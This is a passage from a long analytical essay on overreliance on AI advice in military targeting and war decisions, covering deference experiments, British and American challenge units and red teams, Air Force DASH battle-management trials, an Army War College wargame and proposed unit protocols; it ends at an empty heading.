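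The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and its advice was random. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in those cases, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. In disagreements, each group also reversed more than 60% of its decisions about whether to fire.

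Participants were more likely to keep their answer if it was right or if they had identified civilians. Those who deferred to the AI had been less confident at the start. The symbol was gone and participants had received no feedback on earlier rounds, so they had only a faint memory to weigh against the judgment of a machine that most of them considered intelligent.

That probably explains much of the contrast with West Point, where Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which participants could tell the right answer from the picture. By the rough estimate above, young civilians in those rounds gave up perhaps a third of their correct answers, while Holbrook's participants gave up well over half of their answers when the robot disagreed. The tasks and samples differ too much for an exact comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military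 targeting and that they had no military sample. But a targeting officer without a recent image is in much the same position as their participants, and cadet-style training may do little to help her until she has one.

### Isolating the effect of training

West Point could measure the effect of its AI lessons by staggering them. The academy would randomly assign half of the cadets in a compulsory course to take the lessons in the first term and the other half to take them in the second, and researchers would test everyone between the terms. Both halves would be in the same year and have the same military training, so a difference in their results would most likely be due to the lessons. Tossell's three-month study shows that researchers can randomly assign cadets within a real course.

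The experiment should also separate general knowledge of AI from practice with its failures. Within each half, researchers could randomly choose some cadets to practise with an aircraft-recognition system that sometimes makes mistakes, and to learn afterwards which answers were wrong. The others would spend the same time practising with a system that is always right. This would produce four groups:

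| | AI lessons first term | AI lessons second term |
|---|---|---|
| **Practises with a system that makes mistakes** | Both kinds of training | Practice with failures only |
| **Practises with a system that is always right** | Lessons only | Neither |

Every cadet would get the same amount of aircraft practice, so that no group became better at the task. The AI in the test might be right in 90 rounds out of 100. Cadets would earn marks for accuracy, not for taking part. Researchers would count only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer. If cadets were right 77% of the time on their own, each would be wrong in about 20 of the 90 rounds the AI got right, which is enough to measure whether the training made them reject good corrections. A separate task, in which the AI sometimes failed to announce a hostile aircraft, would measure omission errors.

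The test would need more data than the 2025 study collected. Cadets in that study followed 8.3% of wrong recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting training that halved this rate, researchers would need about 530 wrong recommendations per group if every answer were independent. Cadets in the 2025 study received only about 250 in all. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. With ten wrong recommendations per cadet and a modest within-cadet correlation of 0.1, about 100 cadets per group would be enough. The course had 529 cadets, so four groups are feasible if nearly everyone takes part. Friends in different groups might share what they had learned, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

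Even a clear result would apply mainly to cadets. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their study with sergeants, officers from other services and people further into their careers. They also want experiments on teams, because staff who follow a procedure that requires too much trust in an AI would make errors even if none of them were biased. They suggest that something similar happened with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they consider early reports that analysts had only seconds per target "likely incorrect", and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for the analysts would not have changed the main decision.

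## Government bodies whose job is to object

Training analysts to doubt a machine does little good if the mistake lies in a decision by their commanders or ministers. Britain and the United States have offices and procedures for questioning decisions at that level. Most are older than AI decision support. Governments created them largely to counter groupthink, in which members of a group conform so closely that they stop examining a decision properly. Some scholars and officials now want them to challenge AI recommendations as well.

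### Britain after the Iraq Inquiry

In July 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded that Britain had failed to achieve its stated objectives in Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018) is a short handbook that condenses the inquiry's 2.6 million words for officials who plan military operations.

The handbook centres on a checklist of ten questions, from why Britain should care about a conflict to whether the policy is working. To answer the one about what is happening now, officials must ask whether their sources are telling them what they want to hear, and whether the decision rests on only one or two pieces of analysis. The handbook also lists warning signs, such as planning around a best-case scenario or nobody questioning something that is obviously wrong. If a proposed operation rests on one model's output, these questions would lead officials to check that output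 first, although the handbook was not written with AI in mind.

A guide to "reasonable challenge" at the back of the document makes it a duty both to offer objections and to invite them. The person objecting should be brief and polite, give evidence, and speak before it is too late to change course. She doesn't need to have a solution, and a private conversation may work better than a large meeting. The person hearing the objection should consider it seriously, give reasons for rejecting it, and never sideline her afterwards.

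A monitoring pilot in an airline cockpit can take control if a challenge goes unanswered. A British official, by contrast, has to accept the decision once her superiors have considered her objection, and can use the whistleblowing process only if they have broken the rules on proper conduct. This is reasonable in a democracy, where elected ministers decide on war, but it also means a minister can hear an objection without acting on it.

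In *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, Roberts objected that the handbook dealt only superficially with Britain's poor record in joint political and military decisions. In a 2013 study for the think tank Chatham House, de Waal had found that ministers and civil servants were reluctant to challenge military opinion. They feared being accused of interfering in military planning and worried about the armed forces' close relationship with the media, and advice on how to object politely does not remove either fear.

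Chilcot saw informal "sofa" government as part of the problem because it lacks the duty to challenge that comes with formal meetings. But the head of the civil service rejected a proposal to let officials inform Parliament if ministers failed to consult colleagues on major decisions, according to Civil Service World's *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*. The duty to challenge therefore has little outside enforcement.

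In March 2018 the British government described its new decision process as "Chilcot compliant". The next month it joined air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack in Douma, and The Tablet's *Did the May administration follow its own prescriptions* asked whether ministers had followed the process. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the records that would show who objected and what happened next are secret.

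In 2024, Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry also found groupthink in advice on preparing for a pandemic, and recommended regular red teams from outside government. The finding suggests that the lesson from Iraq had not spread far, although much of the pandemic planning predated the handbook and had nothing to do with defence.

The *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021), from the ministry's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, provides methods for this kind of challenge. It is meant to correct faulty judgements before they become fixed in decision-makers' minds. It is for individuals as well as teams, so a planner can use it without waiting for a formal red team. In a pre-mortem, a common red-team method, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. A staff using AI could imagine that a strike has hit the wrong building, then ask which database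 entry was out of date and who could have noticed.

### Britain's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge

Since January 2022 the ministry has also had a permanent challenge unit, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). A net assessment compares the long-term strengths and weaknesses of a country and its adversary, including their economies, politics, technology and armed forces. SONAC reports directly to the defence secretary. Policy Exchange, the think tank that first proposed the unit, expected this to let its staff tell senior leaders things they might not want to hear (*The MoD’s newly independent ‘net assessment’ capability can make a huge difference*, 2022).

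Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) reports that a core team of about 25 people ran almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years. Staff also ran faster exercises on urgent subjects such as Ukraine, and people across defence could submit "challenge papers" setting out a different view.

SONAC also exchanges criticism with other bodies. Foreign Office research analysts share papers with SONAC and the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence arm, provides information that can rebut SONAC's assessments. SONAC runs red-team exercises with the Centre and the ministry's science laboratory, and has co-funded a training pack on challenge with the Foreign Office. These exchanges, like the separate sensor feeds in missile warning, are most valuable when each body has evidence the others lack.

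It is hard to tell how much effect SONAC has had, because the published figures count exercises, not the decisions they changed. Its first director, Rob Johnson, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022) inquiry that "we must challenge assumptions", but also that the government's main security strategy was sound and its policies had broadly proved correct. He may have been right, and a serving official could hardly attack government policy at a public hearing. But if SONAC's staff object only in private, outsiders cannot judge their work.

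In July 2025 a minister said that the government had no plans to abolish SONAC, which by then had about 30 staff (Ministry of Defence, 2025). Malcolm Chalmers, the new Head of Review and Challenge, would oversee its work without managing its staff, and would also be the defence secretary's strategic adviser. The advisory role gives the unit a direct route to the defence secretary, but Chalmers may find it awkward to challenge a policy he helped to shape. Lester (2026), in *Give Process a Chance*, calls SONAC a useful attempt to strengthen strategic thinking in a ministry where responsibility was fragmented and decisions were often slow.

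### Team B and its estimates

The best-known American exercise of this kind shows how a challenge can push an estimate in the wrong direction. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, use its secret evidence to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. Two panels dealt with missile accuracy and air defences, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims. There was good reason for a second opinion, because in the 1960s CIA analysts had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

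Pipes's panel argued that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. It concluded that these leaders sought superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. The CIA's own estimate that year became more alarming.

The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that such a system might already be in service. This suggestion was almost impossible to disprove because it treated missing evidence as a sign of secrecy.

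A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. Team B cannot be responsible for all of this, since the overestimates began two years before it met, but it pushed the agency toward the same error.

The organisers deliberately chose people for the Pipes panel who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 concluded that this choice had largely determined the result. A red team of people who already dislike an AI system could likewise turn algorithm aversion into official advice. To guard against this, an organisation could record both the red team's and the machine's predictions and later compare them with what happened. British civil servants have some practice at this through Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament in which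 about 1,300 of them answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, has a better record of challenging the CIA. It argued that military spending was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the CIA believed. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of that burden, from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The CIA did so mainly because it had new information about Soviet prices, so the office does not deserve all the credit, but it had been right that the earlier estimate was too low.

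The office had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million a year, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Krepinevich's *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* credits it with often contrarian work that changed American strategy, but Krepinevich once worked there, so this is a friendly account. Lubin's *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley had long accused the office of wasting money.

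On 13 March 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office and reassigned its staff. In October 2025, the Washington Post reported that he had restored it in a downgraded form. But in July 2026, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of War, 2026) still listed the office and its director's post as disestablished. A smaller office may now exist without the former director's post, but either way the office has lost much of its standing.

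Hegseth could close the office without asking Congress. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had more protection because Congress created it in 1983, and by law no weapon system can enter full production without its approval. Hegseth made deep cuts to it in 2025, CBS News reports, but did not abolish it. A challenge unit that exists only because a minister wants it can lose its staff and budget under the next minister, so a legal basis helps. Even with a legal basis, the testers who found faults in Patriot training could not make the Army fix them.

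### Standards for written analysis

The United States also requires ordinary analysts to question their own conclusions. In 2002 its intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A 2004 law then required the agencies to produce alternative analysis, and Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, sets standards for their reports. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain their uncertainty.

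The directive distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which is how strong the basis for a judgement is. It ties the words for likelihood to numbers, so "likely" means 55–80%. An analyst might think it 70% likely that a building is a barracks but have low confidence, because her only evidence is one old report.

AI systems often give a single score that measures neither how likely a judgment is to be right nor how good the evidence for it is. An image-recognition model may label a building "barracks, 0.92", but this doesn't mean that the model is right 92% of the time, and the score doesn't account for the image being a year old. To meet the directive's standard, a recommendation would need a tested error rate for similar cases, the date and source of its evidence, and at least one other thing the building might be.

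### A proposal for AI advice on going to war

One scholarly proposal would extend this tradition to AI advice on whether to go to war. It mainly concerns intelligence analysts who work with AI and the political leaders who act on their reports, not officers who choose targets. It combines education in AI literacy, a challenge function and institutions that support both. The education would include role-playing games and fiction about over-reliance on machines, but as the West Point study showed, there is little evidence so far that general lessons about AI prevent errors.

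Existing bodies such as SONAC could challenge AI-generated assessments by testing them. Staff could treat the software's output as they would a report from another analyst, who may be mistaken. The proposal acknowledges the risk that treating software as a colleague may lead people to trust it more. To support these challenges, institutions would record who used which output, allow analysts to demand an explanation before accepting a recommendation, and have leaders visibly welcome objections.

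The proposal rightly treats these parts as dependent on one another, since a trained analyst is of little use if nobody will listen to her. But its evidence consists mostly of examples of challenge bodies, not tests of whether they improve decisions. It also treats different kinds of red teaming as the same. A government could be very good at attacking an AI model to find out how it fails and still go to war on its ministers' false assumption about the enemy, which attacking the war plan might have revealed.

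The proposal also suggests that adversarial training could push AI systems to question their own recommendations. In adversarial training, developers show a model inputs designed to fool it so that it learns to resist them. This can make the model harder to deceive, but it does not teach it that a database is out of date.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, gave more specific advice in a 2024 report for British intelligence organisations. It recommended training analysts and decision-makers to interpret AI-enriched intelligence, presenting technical details in layers so that readers can find as much as they need, and formally accrediting the systems. It also proposed short, optional expert briefings immediately before important national security meetings that depend on such intelligence. The timing would help because a minister who learned about a system's weaknesses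 two years ago has probably forgotten them. But if the briefings are optional, the most confident ministers may be the most likely to skip them.

### Software that criticises analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is funding AI that questions human analysts' work. Its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is developing software that reads an analyst's draft, points out evidence she may have missed, and comments on the strengths and weaknesses of her reasoning. The analyst decides what to change.

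The software has practical advantages over a human red team. It can comment on every draft within minutes, and a junior analyst doesn't risk her career by criticising a senior colleague if the software does it for her. It could also check a report that another AI system helped to write.

But the critic can be wrong too. An analyst may delete a sound argument because the software flagged it, which would be a commission error caused by a tool meant to prevent such errors. The critic may also share blind spots with the system it is checking. If it attaches several comments to every draft, analysts may come to ignore them, as Skitka's students ignored the constant "Verify" prompt. Researchers could test for these problems by giving analysts a mix of sound and flawed drafts and counting both the errors they fix and the sound arguments they delete.

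In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI recommendation and a language model that argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and people usually did not feel that the language model added much to their workload. The participants were volunteers in an experiment, but the result suggests that a critic should argue directly against the AI's recommendation.

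### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred choice. Leaders like the role because it guarantees an objection without anyone having to feel disloyal. Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. This is encouraging for teams that use AI, because an AI's recommendation resembles an expert's.

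Sincere dissent appears to work better than assigned dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had someone assigned to play the part. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Assigning the role weakened the effect even when the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. A related experiment by Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original position, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it.

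Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate procedure. The researchers observed which further information each group asked for. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate procedure to stop groups from seeking only information that supported the option they preferred.

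The dissenters in these experiments had no commander to answer to and faced no consequences for disagreeing, and the researchers did not test AI advice. Still, the results suggest that a staff should look for people who actually disagree before it appoints a devil's advocate. One way is to have several analysts write down their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Any analyst who reached a different answer from the software can then explain why. If nobody did, the staff can still appoint a devil's advocate, which is better than hearing no objection.

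### Do structured techniques improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for making reasoning visible and open to challenge. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, an analyst lists every plausible explanation in a table, compares each with every piece of evidence, and looks for evidence against it. The method should help her avoid settling on the first explanation that fits.

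Agencies adopted such techniques with little evidence that they made judgements more accurate. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate them. In a small review of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. This helps a minister prepare for surprises, but it does not show that the analysts were right more often.

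Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) measured accuracy directly in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Fifty intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using information from which the researchers could calculate the correct answers. Some of the analysts had just learned a method called analysis of competing hypotheses and used it for the task. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts without the training.

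In a second paper on these analysts, published in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps. They found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The study tested one technique, newly learned and applied to one artificial problem, so it is not a fair test of every structured method. But agencies can't assume that filling in a table will catch an AI's mistakes, particularly if the AI supplied the hypotheses and evidence in the table.

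Combining separate judgements did help. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because independent mistakes partly cancel out, which is another reason to collect analysts' estimates before they see the machine's.

### Where a red team should sit

Micah Zenko, who studied red teams in military, intelligence and business organisations for his book *Red Team* (2015), argues that the leader must want criticism and be willing to act on it. He also stresses the team's position in the organisation. People in a remote office will probably not see a plan until it is too late to change, and decision-makers can ignore them. But people who work too closely with the planners may come to share their assumptions, or may depend on them for promotion.

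If a red team reports to a minister, planners can't block its objections on their way up. But the team then depends on the minister, who may be the person whose assumptions most need questioning. One solution is for the team to report to the minister while an outside body sets its budget and protects its members' jobs. The team would also need the right to see the raw evidence behind an AI recommendation, and the government may have to write that right into its contract with the software company.

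A challenge unit can also end up promoting a policy. Before the Iraq War, a group under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, produced its own assessment of the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith defended the work as healthy criticism of the CIA. Senator Carl Levin called it manipulated intelligence that supported the policy the administration already wanted. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the group's activities had been legal but inappropriate, because it had given senior officials its conclusions without clearly showing that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

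Like the groups the challenge literature recommends, Feith's group was small, questioned an established view and had access to senior leaders. But it challenged the agencies for finding too little evidence of a link and did not apply the same scepticism to its own case. With AI, such a group could rerun a model with different settings until it produced the answer a minister wanted. A unit should therefore have to record every run, not only the one it shows the minister, and let the analysts it criticises reply in the same document. SONAC's exchanges with Defence Intelligence provide a version of that reply.

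### Objections from allies

Allies can challenge an AI recommendation in a way that no single government fully controls. The proposal on going to war suggests using NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for this. If one ally distrusts an AI-supported assessment, the time the others spend trying to persuade it could prevent a hasty decision, but it could also delay a justified response to an attack.

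The Iraq War shows how valuable an ally's objection can be and how easily it can get lost. American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him and did not let American officers question him before the war. A US commission later reported that a German official had warned a CIA officer in 2002 that the informant might be making things up. CIA leaders disputed how far up the agency the warning was passed, and Secretary of State Colin Powell still included the claim in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

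The German official's doubt was valuable because he was closer to the source than the Americans were. An ally that uses the same AI platform and data will have much less to add. An ally's challenge also needs a named person on the receiving side who has to answer it.

### From weeks to minutes

Most of these methods developed around written estimates that take weeks or months to produce. SONAC held a formal red-team exercise about once every three weeks. The US Army hopes that Maven can help a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which is too many for a red team to debate each one.

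Decisions about going to war usually leave more time, even when an AI system produces its part of the advice in minutes, so officials can ask whether the deadline is real. *The Good Operation* lists it as a warning sign when politics or military planning, rather than events in the world, shortens the time for a decision. Fast software could easily shorten it too, if a minister expects an answer by noon because the system delivered its recommendation at nine.

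When decisions must be made faster, a red team can examine the system before the crisis instead of reviewing each recommendation during it. The team could check which databases the software relies on, how old their entries are, and what score is enough to put a building on a list. It could also compare a random sample of past recommendations with evidence the software did not use. If 5% of the recommendations share a serious fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If only 1% do, the same sample has a 45% chance, and the team would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%.

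The red team's findings then have to become something a watch officer can use in seconds. Suppose the sample shows that most errors involve buildings without a recent image. Commanders could agree on a maximum age for images and have the software hold back any recommendation based on an older one until somebody gets a newer image. The officer would not have to argue the point during a crisis, because the red team would have settled it months earlier. But an update to the software or its data could introduce new faults, so the team would need to sample again after every major change.

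## AI-supported military staffs: exercises and rules

A red team can test a system months before a crisis, but the people who will use it also need practice. Since 2025 American staffs have rehearsed with AI that drafts complete plans, which the armed forces call courses of action. A plan is harder to check than a label on an image because it may combine bombers, tankers, jammers and satellites, and a mistake about any one of them can make the whole plan fail.

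The US Air Force has published the most about such rehearsals. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. The developers build AI tools, and the battle managers try them in simulated combat.

### The DASH experiments

Four companies took part in the first experiment and six in each of the next three, alongside a team of Air Force programmers. Canadian battle managers joined the first and third experiments, and British battle managers joined the third. The May 2026 experiment, called MASH, linked the three earlier tasks.

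| | Task for the AI | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH 1, April 2025** | List possible actions towards an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply | Team decisions seven times as fast | Errors about as common as people's |
| **DASH 2, July 2025** | Choose the best weapon for a target | Recommendations 16 times as fast | Errors about as common as people's; one tool's options about 70% valid |
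| **DASH 3, September 2025** | Draft a full course of action | Up to 90% faster | Best tool's options 97% valid, people's 48% |
| **MASH, May 2026** | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No rate reported |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in the first experiment fought one scenario with their usual equipment, then similar scenarios with the new tools, to measure the tools' benefit. Because crews always used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

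In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew can read. In practice the crew looks at the top of a ranked list, so the share of valid options among the top few matters most, but the published results give only overall rates.

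The speed figures also depend on what the Air Force counted. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes the 16-fold figure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold figure for the same experiment, because the AI generated ten plans in about eight seconds while people needed 16 minutes for three. The eight seconds exclude the time a person needs to check whether any of the ten plans would work.

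Some of the software's recommendations would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that the errors were subtle. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. Many of the tools also gave reasons for their rankings, which made the battle managers more confident. But an explanation for choosing an infrared weapon may sound sensible while leaving out the cloudy weather.

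### Behind the 97% and the 48%

DASH 3 produced the series' best-known result. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. Cutting 19 minutes to one would save about 95%, so the saving of "up to 90%" in the same release presumably comes from a different comparison. Henley doesn't define a valid plan, identify the judges, or say whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

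The two rates do not compare like with like, since 97% is the score of the best tool and 48% appears to cover all the people. The Air Force did not publish an average for the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, volunteered several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting naval vessel, and put them under stress. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare.
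- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background. People forgot parts of it, and the software did not.
- The company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.
- Secrecy rules meant that everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the real networks and data.

Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

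The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully reproduce weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The software in DASH 2 had made mistakes involving clouds, and DASH 3 gave the new tools less opportunity to repeat that kind of mistake than a real operation would.

Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss. A real crisis would also bring unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little time. If the figures are roughly right, an officer who replaces the machine's plan with her own will usually make things worse, unless she has a specific reason to think the machine's plan is bad.

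None of the published accounts mentions planted errors or counts how often battle managers overrode the AI. The DASH 3 release does describe how their trust grew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her reaction may have been reasonable, but approving every plan from the best tool would also score 97%, so the results don't show whether the officers were judging the plans.

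The same people might struggle to catch the other 3%. Someone who writes a valid plan less than half the time on an unfamiliar problem may not recognise an invalid one. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' weapons and sensors. He would presumably also struggle to notice when an AI had misused them.

MASH came closer to giving operators practice in challenging AI. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the organisers asked the battle managers to act as "expert evaluators" and stress-test the AI's reasoning while the developers sat behind them. This is a good way to improve the software, but it shows less about whether operators would challenge the AI in daily use, when nobody has just told them to look for faults. MASH also passed the output of one company's tool to the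 next. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 91% of the time. An operator who saw only the final plan could not tell where it had gone wrong.

The Air Force could measure overrides with little extra effort. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which Air Force researchers already recorded how crews worked through each step, and the scenario changed the rules of engagement partway through. Hartzler, a scientist working with the same Air Force laboratory, recorded in an experiment how often people verified and rejected automated advice at different levels of trust. To measure overrides, a DASH crew would need only a few runs with a known bad plan at the top of the list and a few with a good plan that looked odd.

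### A flawed plan at the Army War College

A staff wargame on 18 July 2025 suggests what such a test might find. The game, described in Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*, was part of a US Army War College course for staff officers and used a scenario set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Earlier games had made the instructors wary, so they discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as the instructors allowed it, the officers asked Donovan for a plan.

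The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The officers built on it for half an hour before they noticed the problem. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

They also acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. The officers found the flaw themselves, and a team without AI might also have spent half an hour on a bad first draft. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might have accounted for the resource limits. The remark is still revealing, because it came after the contrary evidence was available.

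In another exercise that month, student strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about what it has no precedent for. One exercise with a 2024 model is weak evidence for that, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. It is better evidence that the students and the AI shared a blind spot, which the facilitator noticed because he had watched earlier classes discuss the same region.

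Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult the AI, and to "break" models in training to learn how the models fail. The second idea has some experimental support, since the life-support trainees who had seen missed alarms were much quicker to catch the next one.

### Protocols for a unit

Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that checklists help much while the technology changes so quickly. Others want armed forces to write procedures now. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) recommends five procedures that a unit could adopt without changing the software. Both views have some merit, because a rule about one model's quirks may be obsolete after the next update, while a rule to check an image's age will last.

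**Criteria for use.** CSET wants commanders to decide in advance where, when and for what purposes their staff may use an AI system, and to withdraw it if conditions change. For instance, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might fail in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The criteria should also cover who uses the system. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could mislead a senior commander who doesn't know enough about the subject to notice what is missing.

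The US Navy's rules for its Close-in Weapons System, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, are an existing model for this. The gun can fire without a human command, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure. The Army did roughly the reverse with its Patriot air defense system, making automatic engagement the default.

**Certification.** CSET proposes requiring operators involved in lethal operations to pass an exam and recertifying whole units regularly. The Patriot crews were also certified, but for performing drills. An exam on an AI system would have to test judgement instead, and units would have to retake it after major updates. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns in a handbook for commanders that systems that keep adapting are particularly hard to certify.

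CSET proposes that each unit have a responsible-AI officer, who would pass on news about the AI system, teach colleagues about it and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET compares the post to those in existing safety programmes. Like a red team, the officer would need some independence from the commander, whose mistakes the officer might have to report.

The same officer would keep an incident log of the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. If the log contains only harmful strikes and wrong recommendations, the unit will gradually learn to distrust its software, so she could also record good recommendations that somebody rejected. A useful entry would include the recommendation, its date, the evidence behind it, what the staff did, and what turned out to be true.

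Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. Whether a force can do this at high speed depends on how many reviewers it chooses to assign. Suppose it handles 1,000 targets a day and spends ten minutes reviewing each one at each of three stages. That takes 500 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on duty at any time. Review would delay each target by half an hour, but the force would still get through 1,000 a day.

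**Rehearsal without the system.** A study from NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre for command and control, lists loss of skill among the risks of automation. An enemy may also cut the staff off from the software. Delaporte (*Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, 2026) notes that the digital networks behind these tools are fragile in combat and wants training to include "cognitive resilience". DASH offers a ready-made format for this rehearsal, because its crews first fight a scenario without AI.

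Somebody also has to pass knowledge between the people who build a system and the people who use it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who do this integrators. Their article is about decisions to go to war, but the job would be similar in a targeting cell. If developers know that a model does badly in snow, an integrator makes sure the operators hear about it before winter. The integrator also gets the developers to display the age of every image if operators need to see it.

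Müller and colleagues argue that organisations overlook integrators because their work is invisible when it goes well, and that after a failure people blame the design or the user. They illustrate the gap between design and user with Japanese naval codes in 1942. The codes were mathematically sound, but their users did not know how to handle them and reused a codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover the planned attack there.

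They also point out that some mistakes are hard to learn from. A navy eventually discovers that its codes are insecure, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a war was necessary. An incident log will therefore help staffs learn much more from misidentified buildings than from advice on whether to fight.

These protocols borrow from aviation safety and from older weapons, and no trial has yet compared units that follow them with units that don't.

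### What the rules require

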